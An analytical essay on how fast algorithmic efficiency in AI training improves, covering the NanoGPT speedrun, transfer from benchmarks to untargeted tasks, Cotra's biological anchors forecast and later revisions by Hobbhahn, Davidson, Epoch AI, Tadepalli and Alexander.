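The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Every contestant uses eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those 22 months, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The halving time was 4.4 months, compared with 16 months for ImageNet.

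Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that nearly all of this gain came from using fewer FLOP, with other improvements adding only a factor of about 1.1. Gundlach puts the rate of progress at just 1.6 times a year, a halving time of about 17 months. This is slower than a rate calculated over two years because the contest began with a design much like GPT-2's from 2019, so Gundlach spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over seven years.

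METR's analysis of where the ideas came from supports the longer period. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, existing ideas that they adapted contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas that began in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the new ideas account for only about 14% of the gain. Most of the progress on this narrow target therefore came from methods that researchers had developed for something else, which favours transfer. But the gain came only when people began choosing and tuning those methods for the task.

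Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This shows that their developers found it worth using, but not how much compute it saved them. Gundlach reports that the speedrun's gains were only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for the original model. The larger model was twelve times the size but used the same kind of text, so the comparison tests scale and hardly tests new tasks.

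The experiments by Zhao and colleagues happen to test two of the speedrun's techniques on different text and larger models. QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that the attention mechanism compares, gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 3 billion. ReLU², an activation function, gained 0.5 and 0.9 points at the same sizes. Neither gain at the smaller size is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although three separate runs of QK-Norm support a real gain. Both techniques came from earlier research, so these results are weaker evidence about whether ideas that contestants developed specifically for the speedrun carry over.

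Some of those ideas can't help much elsewhere. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR Dropped by 20% in 3 Months* (2025), a contestant reports that the model trained noticeably faster with 64 adjustable numbers of a certain kind than with 56 or 72, probably because of how the numbers divide among eight chips. The contestant expects some, but not all, of the other recent improvements to work in larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, also thinks some of its techniques are unlikely to scale.

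### Whether one common factor explains the scores of current models

Tuning a current language model to a benchmark can include training it on the benchmark's questions. A model that has seen those questions will do better on the published test than on fresh questions of the same kind. Zhu's check suggested this may have happened on several benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given score on a published test may therefore fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying skill.

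On the other hand, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the combined capability score closely tracks METR's time horizon. These correlations don't prove that progress is general, because newer models usually have better methods, more compute and broader training data all at once, and any of these could raise every score together. Developers also target many of these tests, so a common factor in the scores may partly reflect what they choose to work on.

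Fang and colleagues used a more informative check for vision. They predicted a network's score on each practical dataset from its average score on the others, controlling for ImageNet accuracy. The average improved the prediction for every dataset except the satellite images, where scores were close to the maximum. Practical image tasks therefore have something in common that ImageNet does not capture. Running the same regression for language models on a group of neglected tasks would show whether those tasks share a trend of their own, though still not how much compute the newer methods save.

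### How to measure the transfer ratio directly

A direct test would retrain old and new methods on tasks chosen after the methods were fixed. Researchers would first write down a complete recipe for each period, such as 2019, 2022 and 2025. Each recipe would have to include the architecture, the optimiser, the general training data and a rule for choosing the settings on a new task. AlgoPerf already requires such a rule. Without one, researchers could tune the newer methods more carefully than the old ones.

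A separate team would then draw the tasks at random from a broad pool, with some similar to existing benchmarks and others very different. It would need test data that no developer had seen. One established benchmark would go through the same procedure as a control, because the ratio must use a benchmark rate from the same years and the same scale of training.

The researchers would train every recipe on every task with several compute budgets and plot the score against compute. They could then pick a score that both the old and the new recipe had actually reached and read off how much compute each needed. If G_B is the compute saving on the benchmark and G_U the saving on an untargeted task,

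transfer ratio = ln G_U / ln G_B

Suppose the new recipe needs 16 times less compute on the benchmark and 6 times less on the untargeted task. The ratio is then ln 6 / ln 16, or 0.65. Repeating the calculation at several scores would show whether the ratio depends on the score, as the halving time does.

The recipes should be several years apart, because the same measurement error changes the ratio more when the benchmark gain is small. If the saving on the untargeted task could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 either way, the ratio in this example lies between 0.55 and 0.74. If the benchmark gain were only twofold, the same error would move the ratio by about 0.38 either way, making the result nearly useless.

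Better data makes the test harder to interpret. A 2025 recipe would probably include web text and expert answers that help with some of the new tasks, and a forecaster may want to know how much of the gain comes from them. Patel and Han's method of combining each year's recipe with each year's data would separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of the recipe. Their experiment resembles this design, but they used well-known benchmarks instead of tasks chosen afterwards.

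The experiment seems feasible at small scale. Scoring the AlgoPerf competition took about 4,300 training runs and 49,000 hours on machines with eight older Nvidia chips, an average of 11 to 12 hours per run. Testing three recipes on ten tasks at four compute budgets, with five tuning trials for each of three random starting points, would require 1,800 runs. At the same average length, these would take about 21,000 hours, less than half the competition's total. Runs near frontier scale would need far more compute, and a small test could miss gains that appear only at large scale.

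The test would also be hard to repeat, because developers could start working on the tasks once the results were public. The pool could include only tasks that an old method can do to some extent and that researchers know how to score. Training a transformative model is not such a task, so a forecaster would still have to judge which of the tested tasks it most resembles.

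## Correcting historical trends for untargeted tasks

Nobody has measured a transfer ratio for anything like the training of transformative AI, so forecasters have had to choose one by judgement. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), commonly called the biological anchors report, is the best-documented attempt. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

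Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how quickly the compute that developers can afford would grow. Training becomes possible when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. In simplified form, the requirement after t years is

required compute = R ÷ (the smaller of 2^(t/h) and M)

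where R is the requirement with 2020 methods, h is the halving time and M is a ceiling, the largest total gain that better methods can bring.

Cotra was very uncertain about R, so she considered six hypotheses, each based on a comparison with biology. The lifetime hypothesis uses the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution hypothesis uses the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome hypothesis assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three start from the computation of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the model must learn to plan, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that they all greatly underestimate the requirement.

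### How Cotra lengthened the halving time

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for ImageNet and a range of 13 to 36 months, which is how the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarised Grace's findings for her. She did not examine Grace's study in detail, because it mostly predates modern neural networks and its results are hard to restate as compute for a fixed task.

Cotra then lengthened these halving times, without using a formula, because both came from targeted problems. Her results differ by hypothesis. In the table, the compute figures are medians, and the implied transfer ratio is 16 months divided by her halving time. The last column assumes a steady fall until methods reach the ceiling.

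| Hypothesis | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Ceiling on total gain | Implied transfer ratio | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 times | 0.38 | 23 |
| Short planning horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 times | 0.44 | 20 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 times | 0.44 | 30 |
| Medium planning horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 times | 0.67 | 20 |
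| Long planning horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 times | 0.67 | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 times | 0.67 | 33 |

Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, for example, the requirement halves five times in ten years, falling 32-fold from 3 × 10^34 to about 9 × 10^32 FLOP. With the unadjusted halving time of 16 months, it would fall about 180-fold. If we average the rates using Cotra's weights, the halving time is about 28 months and the transfer ratio is 0.58.

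These ratios depend on the choice of baseline. The midpoint of Christiano's range on a logarithmic scale is about 22 months. Against that baseline, Cotra's two years imply a ratio of 0.9, which is almost no correction, and her 3.5 years imply 0.5. So a reader who trusts Grace's domains more than ImageNet should see Cotra's adjustment as mild.

The assumed progress is also slower, and the ceiling usually lower, where the initial requirement is small. Presumably a very wasteful procedure, such as repeating evolution, leaves more room for improvement than one that already learns as efficiently as a child. That is sensible, but it means that the halving times reflect how much waste there is to remove as well as transfer from benchmarks. Two people could agree on how well ImageNet methods carry over and still disagree about the amount of waste.

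The numbers in the table are best read as one careful person's guess. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as saying, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She had spent less time on this than on any other major part of her model, and she thought there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment.

### Twenty years of progress, with and without a ceiling

Differences in the halving time compound over a long forecast, but a ceiling can cancel most of them.

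| Halving time | Gain over 20 years without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 100 | With a ceiling of 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | about 1 billion times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 7 |
| 16 months | about 33,000 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 13 |
| 24 months | about 1,000 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 20 |
| 36 months | about 100 times | 100 times | about 100 times | 30 |

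Without a ceiling on efficiency gains, lengthening the doubling time from 16 to 36 months reduces the total gain after twenty years by a factor of more than 300. If gains are capped at a factor of 100, the longer doubling time makes almost no difference to the total after twenty years, though the gains arrive later.

The effect on a forecast date also depends on how fast affordable compute grows. Suppose the requirement is 10 billion times what developers can afford today, and affordable compute grows tenfold every two and a half years. Methods and compute then close the gap together:

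| Halving time | Years to close the gap without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| 16 months | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| 24 months | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 36 months | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In this invented case, quadrupling the rate of progress, from a halving time of 32 months to 8, would bring the date forward by many years if methods could improve indefinitely, but by only about two years under the ceiling, because developers would still have to buy the last ten-million-fold increase. Anyone who replaces Cotra's halving times with faster ones therefore has to reconsider her ceilings too. At a halving time of 8 months, methods would reach a ceiling of 100 in less than four and a half years.

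The ceiling applies to the compute for a transformative model, so a gain of more than 100-fold on a benchmark would not strictly refute it. But it would be strange to expect much less room for improvement on a task that nobody has yet tried to make efficient. A fixed halving time followed by a hard limit would also be a poor description of a task where a slowly improving component comes to dominate the compute, because progress on that task would slow gradually.

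### Hobbhahn's case for faster progress

Two years later, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn adjusted Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His best guess for the halving time was 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his "aggressive" version used 1 to 1.3 years. Against the 16-month baseline, these imply transfer ratios of 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.3 respectively, which in effect removes the discount for untargeted tasks.

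One of his reasons was that he thought Transformers were improving faster than vision models, which would make ImageNet a poor baseline for a system built from Transformers. He also expected AI to speed up its own development, for instance by finding faster ways to multiply matrices or by helping researchers.

Another reason was that the usual estimates leave out what he calls "software for hardware": specialised chips and the software they make possible, compilers, and libraries such as PyTorch. Most of these gains don't reduce the FLOP that a training run needs, so they belong in the hardware trend. A forecaster leaves them out only if that trend is based on the peak speed of chips instead of the compute that developers actually achieved.

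| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Median date at which training is affordable | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

The sixteen years between Cotra's median and Hobbhahn's best guess reflect more than the change in halving time. Hobbhahn also lowered the estimate of how much computation a model needs, from ten times that of a human brain to about a third, and gave the genome and evolution hypotheses far less weight. His personal forecast used the same halving times as his best guess, but its median was about 2041 because he allowed for disruptions that the model omits. By December 2023, he thought even the aggressive version was too slow.

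### Making progress depend on research

Cotra and Hobbhahn both assume that methods improve at a steady rate whatever researchers do. Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, progress depends on research spending, and AI systems do a growing share of that research.

Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous growth. Ideas get harder to find, so a constant research effort brings slower and slower progress, and steady progress needs growing effort. If research inputs grow at a constant rate, then in the long run

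growth of efficiency = r × growth of research inputs

where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The central estimates that Tadepalli lists from other studies run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Suppose r is 1.2 and research inputs grow by 0.5 log points a year. Efficiency then grows by 0.6 log points, a halving time of 14 months. If the growth of research inputs drops to 0.25 log points, the halving time eventually doubles to 28 months. Cotra's constant halving time implicitly assumes that research keeps growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

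Suppose only a third of all research produces general methods that help a neglected task, and that this share stays constant. Research that helps the task then grows as fast as total research. If r is the same, the formula implies that efficiency on the task eventually improves at the same rate as on the benchmark, but from a lower level. The transfer ratio stays below one only if the general share of research shrinks or research on general methods brings lower returns on that task. Heavy spending on expert data for particular tasks may well be shrinking the general share, but small general research budgets alone do not justify a permanent discount.

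Davidson also started from evidence of faster progress than Cotra did. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he cites halving times of 16 and 10 months for ImageNet and says progress in language models seems, if anything, faster. He describes software efficiency as already doubling roughly once a year.

Automation then accelerates algorithmic progress. By the time AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, Davidson expects at least 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research to be automated too, which he estimates would speed up that research about 1.3 times. If the share were 40%, the speed-up would be about 1.8 times. A halving time of one year would fall to about 9 months with the first speed-up and 7 months with the second. A trend from a period when people did nearly all the research can't include this effect, so it would have to be applied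 in addition to any transfer ratio.

Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra, but his median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. Methods account for only part of the difference, since he also allowed for larger training budgets and for using large amounts of compute to run the models. His model does not treat data or training environments as separate inputs, which matters for neglected tasks because they may need better data.

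### Replacing the single number with a distribution

Hobbhahn also argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving time and for the rate at which compute gets cheaper. He wanted distributions that could change over time.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model includes such a distribution for the transfer ratio. It starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a halving time of 9 months), and multiplies it by a "domain transfer multiplier" whose values come from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. The multiplier follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a mean of −0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.488. The median multiplier is e^(−0.410), or 0.66, and 80% of the probability lies between about 0.36 and 1.24. The staff's answers imply roughly a 20% chance that transformative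 models improve faster than vision models did.

The median of 0.66 is almost the same as Cotra's mildest implied ratio, 0.67. But this ratio gives a halving time of 24 months with Cotra's 16-month baseline and 13.6 months with Epoch AI's 9-month baseline. (The technical appendix to Epoch AI's model lists a baseline of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, apparently left over from an earlier version, which would give a halving time of 10 months.) The two forecasts differ more in how fast the benchmark improved than in how well that progress transfers.

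Epoch AI treats the ceiling as uncertain too. Its median is 5.2 orders of magnitude, or a gain of about 160,000 times, with 80% of the probability between roughly 180 times and a trillion. Progress approaches the ceiling smoothly:

actual gain = M × (1 − e^(−G/M))

where G is the gain that steady progress would have brought. With a ceiling M of 1,000, a steady gain of 100 becomes 95, a gain of 1,000 becomes 632, and a gain of 10,000 becomes almost exactly 1,000. The ceiling hardly matters until progress comes within about a factor of ten of it.

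### How Tadepalli pools four estimates

Tadepalli uses a distribution to assess whether AI could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. One of his inputs is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run on tasks it can already do. His figure, 0.92 log points a year, is a weighted average of four estimates.

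| Estimate | Log points per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, net of hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute for image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent part of progress in language models | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The price-based estimate, the most direct of the four, gets half the weight. The weighted average corresponds to a halving time of 9 months. Tadepalli calculates the uncertainty by converting each estimate's published interval into a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and averaging these with the same weights, which gives 0.40. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, or halving times of about 20 to 4 months.

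The true uncertainty is probably wider than Tadepalli states, because his procedure averages the uncertainty within each source but leaves out the disagreement between them. The scale-independent estimate of 0.09 lies far below the bottom of his range, even though it has a sixth of the weight. He also uses the narrower interval for language models, about 4.5 to 14 months, which reflects only one preferred formula. If he had used Ho and colleagues' later interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, the pooled range would run from about 0.3 to 2.6.

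The low estimate, 0.09, may also deserve more weight. Tadepalli asks what happens when compute stays fixed, and in that case gains that appear only as training runs grow may not continue. The low estimate excludes those gains, along with any improvement that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't identify. It is therefore surely too low for progress as a whole, but the other three estimates may be too high for this purpose.

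### Why one input dominates the result

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires two things. AI must become more efficient fast enough to supply ever more research labour, and it must learn to do new research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to people don't hold everything up. The efficiency condition is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs > 1

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold. The equivalent ratio for learning new tasks is 3.45, which is much further above it.

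Tadepalli then drew all six of the model's inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the condition on new tasks in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence.

To find which input matters most, he estimated how much learning each input's exact value would reduce the variance in the outcome, on average. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from combinations of inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

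The 45% figure is specific to this model. The rate of efficiency progress dominates here because its range is wide and its central value is almost exactly at the threshold. In a model where efficiency easily cleared the threshold, the same uncertainty would matter far less.

The result is also very sensitive to transfer, which Tadepalli does not model separately. All four of his estimates come from targeted tests of language or vision, and he applies them to AI research without a discount. With Cotra's mildest transfer ratio, 0.67, the central estimate of the efficiency ratio would be 0.71, and the efficiency condition would hold in roughly 22% of draws instead of 56%. A discount that large may be too pessimistic for AI research, since AI companies now target it heavily, but the central estimate would fall below one at any transfer ratio below about 0.93.

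### A procedure for making the correction

These approaches can be combined into one calculation, which is easiest in log points because gains from different sources add. For example, a forecaster might want to know how much the training compute needed for a neglected text-based task will fall over ten years. The adjustments in this example are invented.

| Step | Adjustment | Log points per year |
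|---|---|---|
| Choose a measured rate | Compute for a fixed loss on text | 1.04 |
| Match the threshold and scale | Subtract 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Apply a transfer ratio | Multiply by 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Add gains the measure leaves out | Add 0.15 | 0.69 |

The starting rate has to measure the same quantity as the forecast. For the first training of a new capability, that means the rate at which training FLOP falls at the frontier, not a catch-up rate or a price trend. In the example, the forecaster starts from Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time.

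The next correction is for differences between the benchmark's circumstances and the task's. Measured progress is slower when the target score was easy to reach by scaling up old models than when it was hard. A trend measured while training runs grew quickly may also overstate progress on a task whose runs will grow slowly, so the forecaster here subtracts 0.24. This adjustment should come before the transfer ratio, so that the ratio does not also include differences of scale.

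The transfer ratio should then reflect only how well methods carry over to a task that nobody works on. It should be near one for a task close to existing benchmarks and lower for a task that depends on data nobody is collecting. If developers might start to target the task, the forecaster can sample a date for that change and use the full benchmark rate from then on.

The calculation should add a gain only if the starting measure excludes it. Loss on text leaves out post-training, so the example adds 0.15 for the part of post-training progress that is expected to carry over to the neglected task. If the forecaster had started from a combined capability score, which already includes post-training, adding 0.15 would count that progress twice. A rare breakthrough is better treated as a separate event with its own probability than spread over the years as a faster trend.

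At a rate of 0.69 log points a year, the compute needed for a task halves every 12 months, a gain of about 1,000 times over ten years. If the gain smoothly approaches a ceiling of 1,000 times, as Epoch AI models it, the ten-year gain is about 630 times. The ceiling should start from the same year as the forecast, because progress since 2020 has already used up part of the ceiling that Cotra set relative to that year.

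The last step is to repeat the calculation with every input, including the ceiling, drawn from a distribution. If the true rate could be half or double the central estimate of 0.69, the ten-year gain before the ceiling applies ranges from about 30 times to a million times. Inputs that depend on each other need to be drawn together. For example, a forecaster who thinks past gains came mostly from larger training runs should usually lower both the rate at fixed scale and their confidence in it. The median and percentiles are more useful than the mean, which a few draws with very high rates would dominate.

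## How the corrected forecasts compare with what happened

Cotra's forecast is now six years old, so its inputs can be checked, though its predicted date cannot yet. Scott Alexander checked them in February 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. He concludes that Cotra went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress. She and Davidson assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, a halving time of 32 months. Epoch AI estimates the improvement at about 200% a year (a factor of 3.0), a halving time of seven and a half months. It also estimates that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year.

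### How much of the error came from methods

Growth factors multiply, so it makes sense to divide the error on a logarithmic scale. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. That forecast was too low by ln(10.7/3.6), or 1.09 log points. Methods account for ln(3.0/1.3), or 0.84, which is 77% of the shortfall.

However, the expected growth of 3.6 is probably a mistake. It matches Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute alone, and Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model. Cotra's own inputs also multiply to about 2.5. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra assumed spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 to 2040, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Those are yearly factors of 1.41 and 1.32, and her average halving time of 28 months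 for methods adds a factor of 1.35.

| Expected growth in effective compute | Measured growth | Share of the error due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year (Alexander) | 10.7 times | 77% |
| 2.5 times a year (Crox) | 10.7 times | 58% |
| 2.5 times a year (Crox) | 12 times (Crox's own total) | 53% |

Methods are still the largest single source of error, but the usual estimate that they account for three quarters of it depends on a doubtful number. With the lower baseline, Cotra and Davidson expected physical compute to grow about 1.9 times a year, roughly half the measured growth factor.

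The comparison is fairest for the years after 2025. For earlier years, Cotra's spending forecast was, if anything, too high. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, but by 2022 she thought this less likely. Methods may therefore explain more of the error in those early years than the table indicates.

### Where the figure of 3.0 comes from

Crox took the 3.0 from Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends and traces it to Ho and colleagues' study of language models. Their pooled halving time was 7.5 months, which they rounded to 8. The unrounded figure gives a factor of 2^(12/7.5), or 3.03, per year.

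Crox's updated version of Davidson's model doesn't test this figure. The model calculates progress from research inputs, so Crox raised the growth of those inputs until the model produced the answer he wanted. If inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or 3.0, a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates beside the 8 months, Amodei's guess and the price-based rate. These don't come from neglected tasks either.

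The main objection to Alexander's post-mortem is that it compares rates of progress on different tasks. The 3.0 measures progress at predicting text, which language-model developers optimise directly. Cotra's 1.3 was a forecast for a task that nobody could optimise directly, and she had assumed slower progress for that reason. The comparison shows that her starting trend was too slow, but not how fast methods improved on the task she was forecasting, which nobody has measured.

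Even allowing for this objection, Cotra's estimate was probably too low by her own view of transfer. If text prediction improves by a factor of 3.0 a year, an untargeted task improves by a factor of 1.3 a year only if the transfer ratio is 0.24 (0.26/1.10). The lowest ratio implied by her halving times was 0.38. Applying her range of 0.38 to 0.67 to the newer trend gives an improvement of between 1.5 and 2.1 times a year.

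The objection does change how much of the error in effective compute comes from each source. At her average ratio of 0.58, methods for the untargeted task would improve by a factor of 1.9 a year, so they would account for only 37% of the error and physical compute for the other 63%.

A stronger defence of Cotra would dispute the 3.0 itself. Patel and Han's controlled experiments found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which a transfer ratio of 0.58 reduces to 1.3, the figure she assumed. But their training runs were small, and the gains may well be larger at the scale of frontier models. Whitfill's argument about selection bias is a better reason to doubt the 3.0 because it applies to that figure directly, though he does not claim to know the direction of the bias.

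### Was AlexNet's score too easy?

Alexander's own explanation is that AlexNet was an "easy task", whereas pushing the frontier of AI is hard. Strictly, the task was ImageNet, and AlexNet's accuracy was the threshold. The measured pace of progress can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the threshold, so a trend measured at an easy threshold could badly understate progress at the frontier.

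The estimates from earlier sections allow a rough test. The table starts from the 30% assumption and changes one thing at a time until it reaches 3.0.

| Change | Resulting rate per year | Share of the error in methods |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adjustment for untargeted tasks | 1.7 times | 31% |
| Replace AlexNet's score with a curve fitted to all ImageNet scores | 2.5 times | 48% |
| Replace images with text | 3.0 times | 21% |

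On these figures, the easy threshold accounts for the largest part of the error, as Alexander thinks. But the 48% is uncertain, because the two ImageNet estimates are statistically compatible and differ in more than the choice of threshold.

A test at AlexNet's scale could miss improvements that matter at the frontier, because some gains grow with scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, in which parts of the attention mechanism share stored values to save memory. This helps little in a small model, where memory is not the constraint, and much more in a big one. A network that needs only about 10^16 FLOP to match AlexNet would hardly benefit from such an invention. The example is imperfect, because saving memory is not the same as saving FLOP.

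Cotra could hardly have avoided this mistake by reading more widely, since Erdil and Besiroglu's study came out two years after her report, but she could have been less certain. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about ImageNet classifiers, although he mainly criticised her reliance on Moore's Law.

### Was the adjustment for untargeted tasks a mistake?

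Without the adjustment, Cotra would have assumed 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. So even if the adjustment was entirely wrong, it explains less than a third of the error in methods and about 18% of the error in effective compute measured from Crox's baseline.

Some independent evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and by 2030. Hadshar converts the median answers of the superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier contests, into a halving time of 1.6 years. This is slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, even though the superforecasters were forecasting the benchmark itself and had no reason to slow the trend for an untargeted task. The same easy threshold may have affected their answers, because the question used AlexNet as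 its reference point. But the answers suggest that a forecaster who left out Cotra's adjustment would have been unlikely to arrive at 3.0 years.

The post-mortem has no evidence on whether the adjustment was right. Cotra could have been right to expect slower progress on untargeted tasks but wrong about how fast progress was on targeted ones. Her overly slow forecast is therefore a reason to revise her estimate for targeted tasks, not to drop the adjustment.

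### Did developers begin to target the task?

A third possibility is that Cotra's reasoning was sound in 2020 but stopped applying because AI companies began training directly for the broad abilities a transformative model would need.

This explanation of the 3.0 doesn't fit the dates. The models Ho and colleagues studied appeared between 2012 and 2023, mostly before companies spent heavily on reinforcement learning environments, and text prediction was a direct target throughout. Ho and colleagues also found no strong evidence of a large acceleration within that period.

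A change in targeting could have contributed to the faster rates measured since, such as the 6-fold yearly gain on combined benchmark scores. Alexander notes that METR's time horizons began growing faster around 2024, but he links the jump to models that reason for longer when they run, and doubts that it contributed much to the error in Cotra's forecast. More reasoning, better post-training and more direct targeting arrived at about the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would need to have measured efficiency on the same task before and after developers began targeting it.

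This possibility matters more for the next forecast than for explaining the last one. Even if Cotra's discount was the right size in 2020, it should now be smaller for any work that companies have begun to train for.

### Would a faster rate have corrected the date?

Alexander argues that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. This overlooks the ceilings she set on the total gain from better methods.

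Take her medium-horizon hypothesis, which needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods and has a ceiling of 1,000. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10^23 FLOP, roughly the figure for GPT-3, and that everything grows at a steady rate. Training then becomes affordable in these years:

| Growth in physical compute | Gain from methods | With the ceiling | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times a year | 1.4 times a year | 2050 | 2047 |
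| 1.9 times | 3.0 times | 2050 | 2035 |
| 3.6 times | 1.4 times | 2036 | 2036 |
| 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 2035 | 2031 |

If the ceiling stays in place and physical compute grows slowly, the faster rate for methods doesn't change the date. Methods reach their limit in a little over six years instead of twenty, but developers still wait until 2050 for the remaining compute. Correcting only the growth of physical compute brings the date forward by 14 years. Alexander's claim holds only with a second correction, which is to remove or greatly raise the ceiling. That seems reasonable, since methods improving threefold a year would have used up a 1,000-fold gain by now.

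When Hadshar put the tournament superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, even though their halving time for methods was shorter than Cotra's. The superforecasters expected compute to get cheaper more slowly, and they expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. These two inputs outweighed the faster progress in methods. Lengthening their halving time to allow for an untargeted task did not significantly change the result.

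Faster inputs also explain less of the shift in Crox's own calculation than in Alexander's account of it. Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work) in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date in the interactive version of the model, to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement, assuming 2022 methods, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP accounted for the rest of the shift.

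Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times more effective compute, so one can estimate how much more is needed from the share that AI can already automate. Crox calls lowering the requirement the more debatable of his two changes, and it is unrelated to algorithmic progress. It is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that Cotra's premises were right apart from the growth rates, because the new requirement is 5,000 times smaller than Davidson's.

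### Has the forecast date failed?

Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect today's approach to AI to fail. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Among the earlier forecasts, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI, so it could come well before AI transforms the economy.

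Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AGI much later. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. About a quarter of the superforecasters, and just over a third of the experts on AI and other global risks, thought AGI was at least 50% likely by then. By comparison, Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050.

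The wording of the question made a large difference. The 13% was for cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. When the question instead defined transformative AI by world economic growth of more than 15% in a year, the median superforecaster's answer for 2070 was 3.75%.

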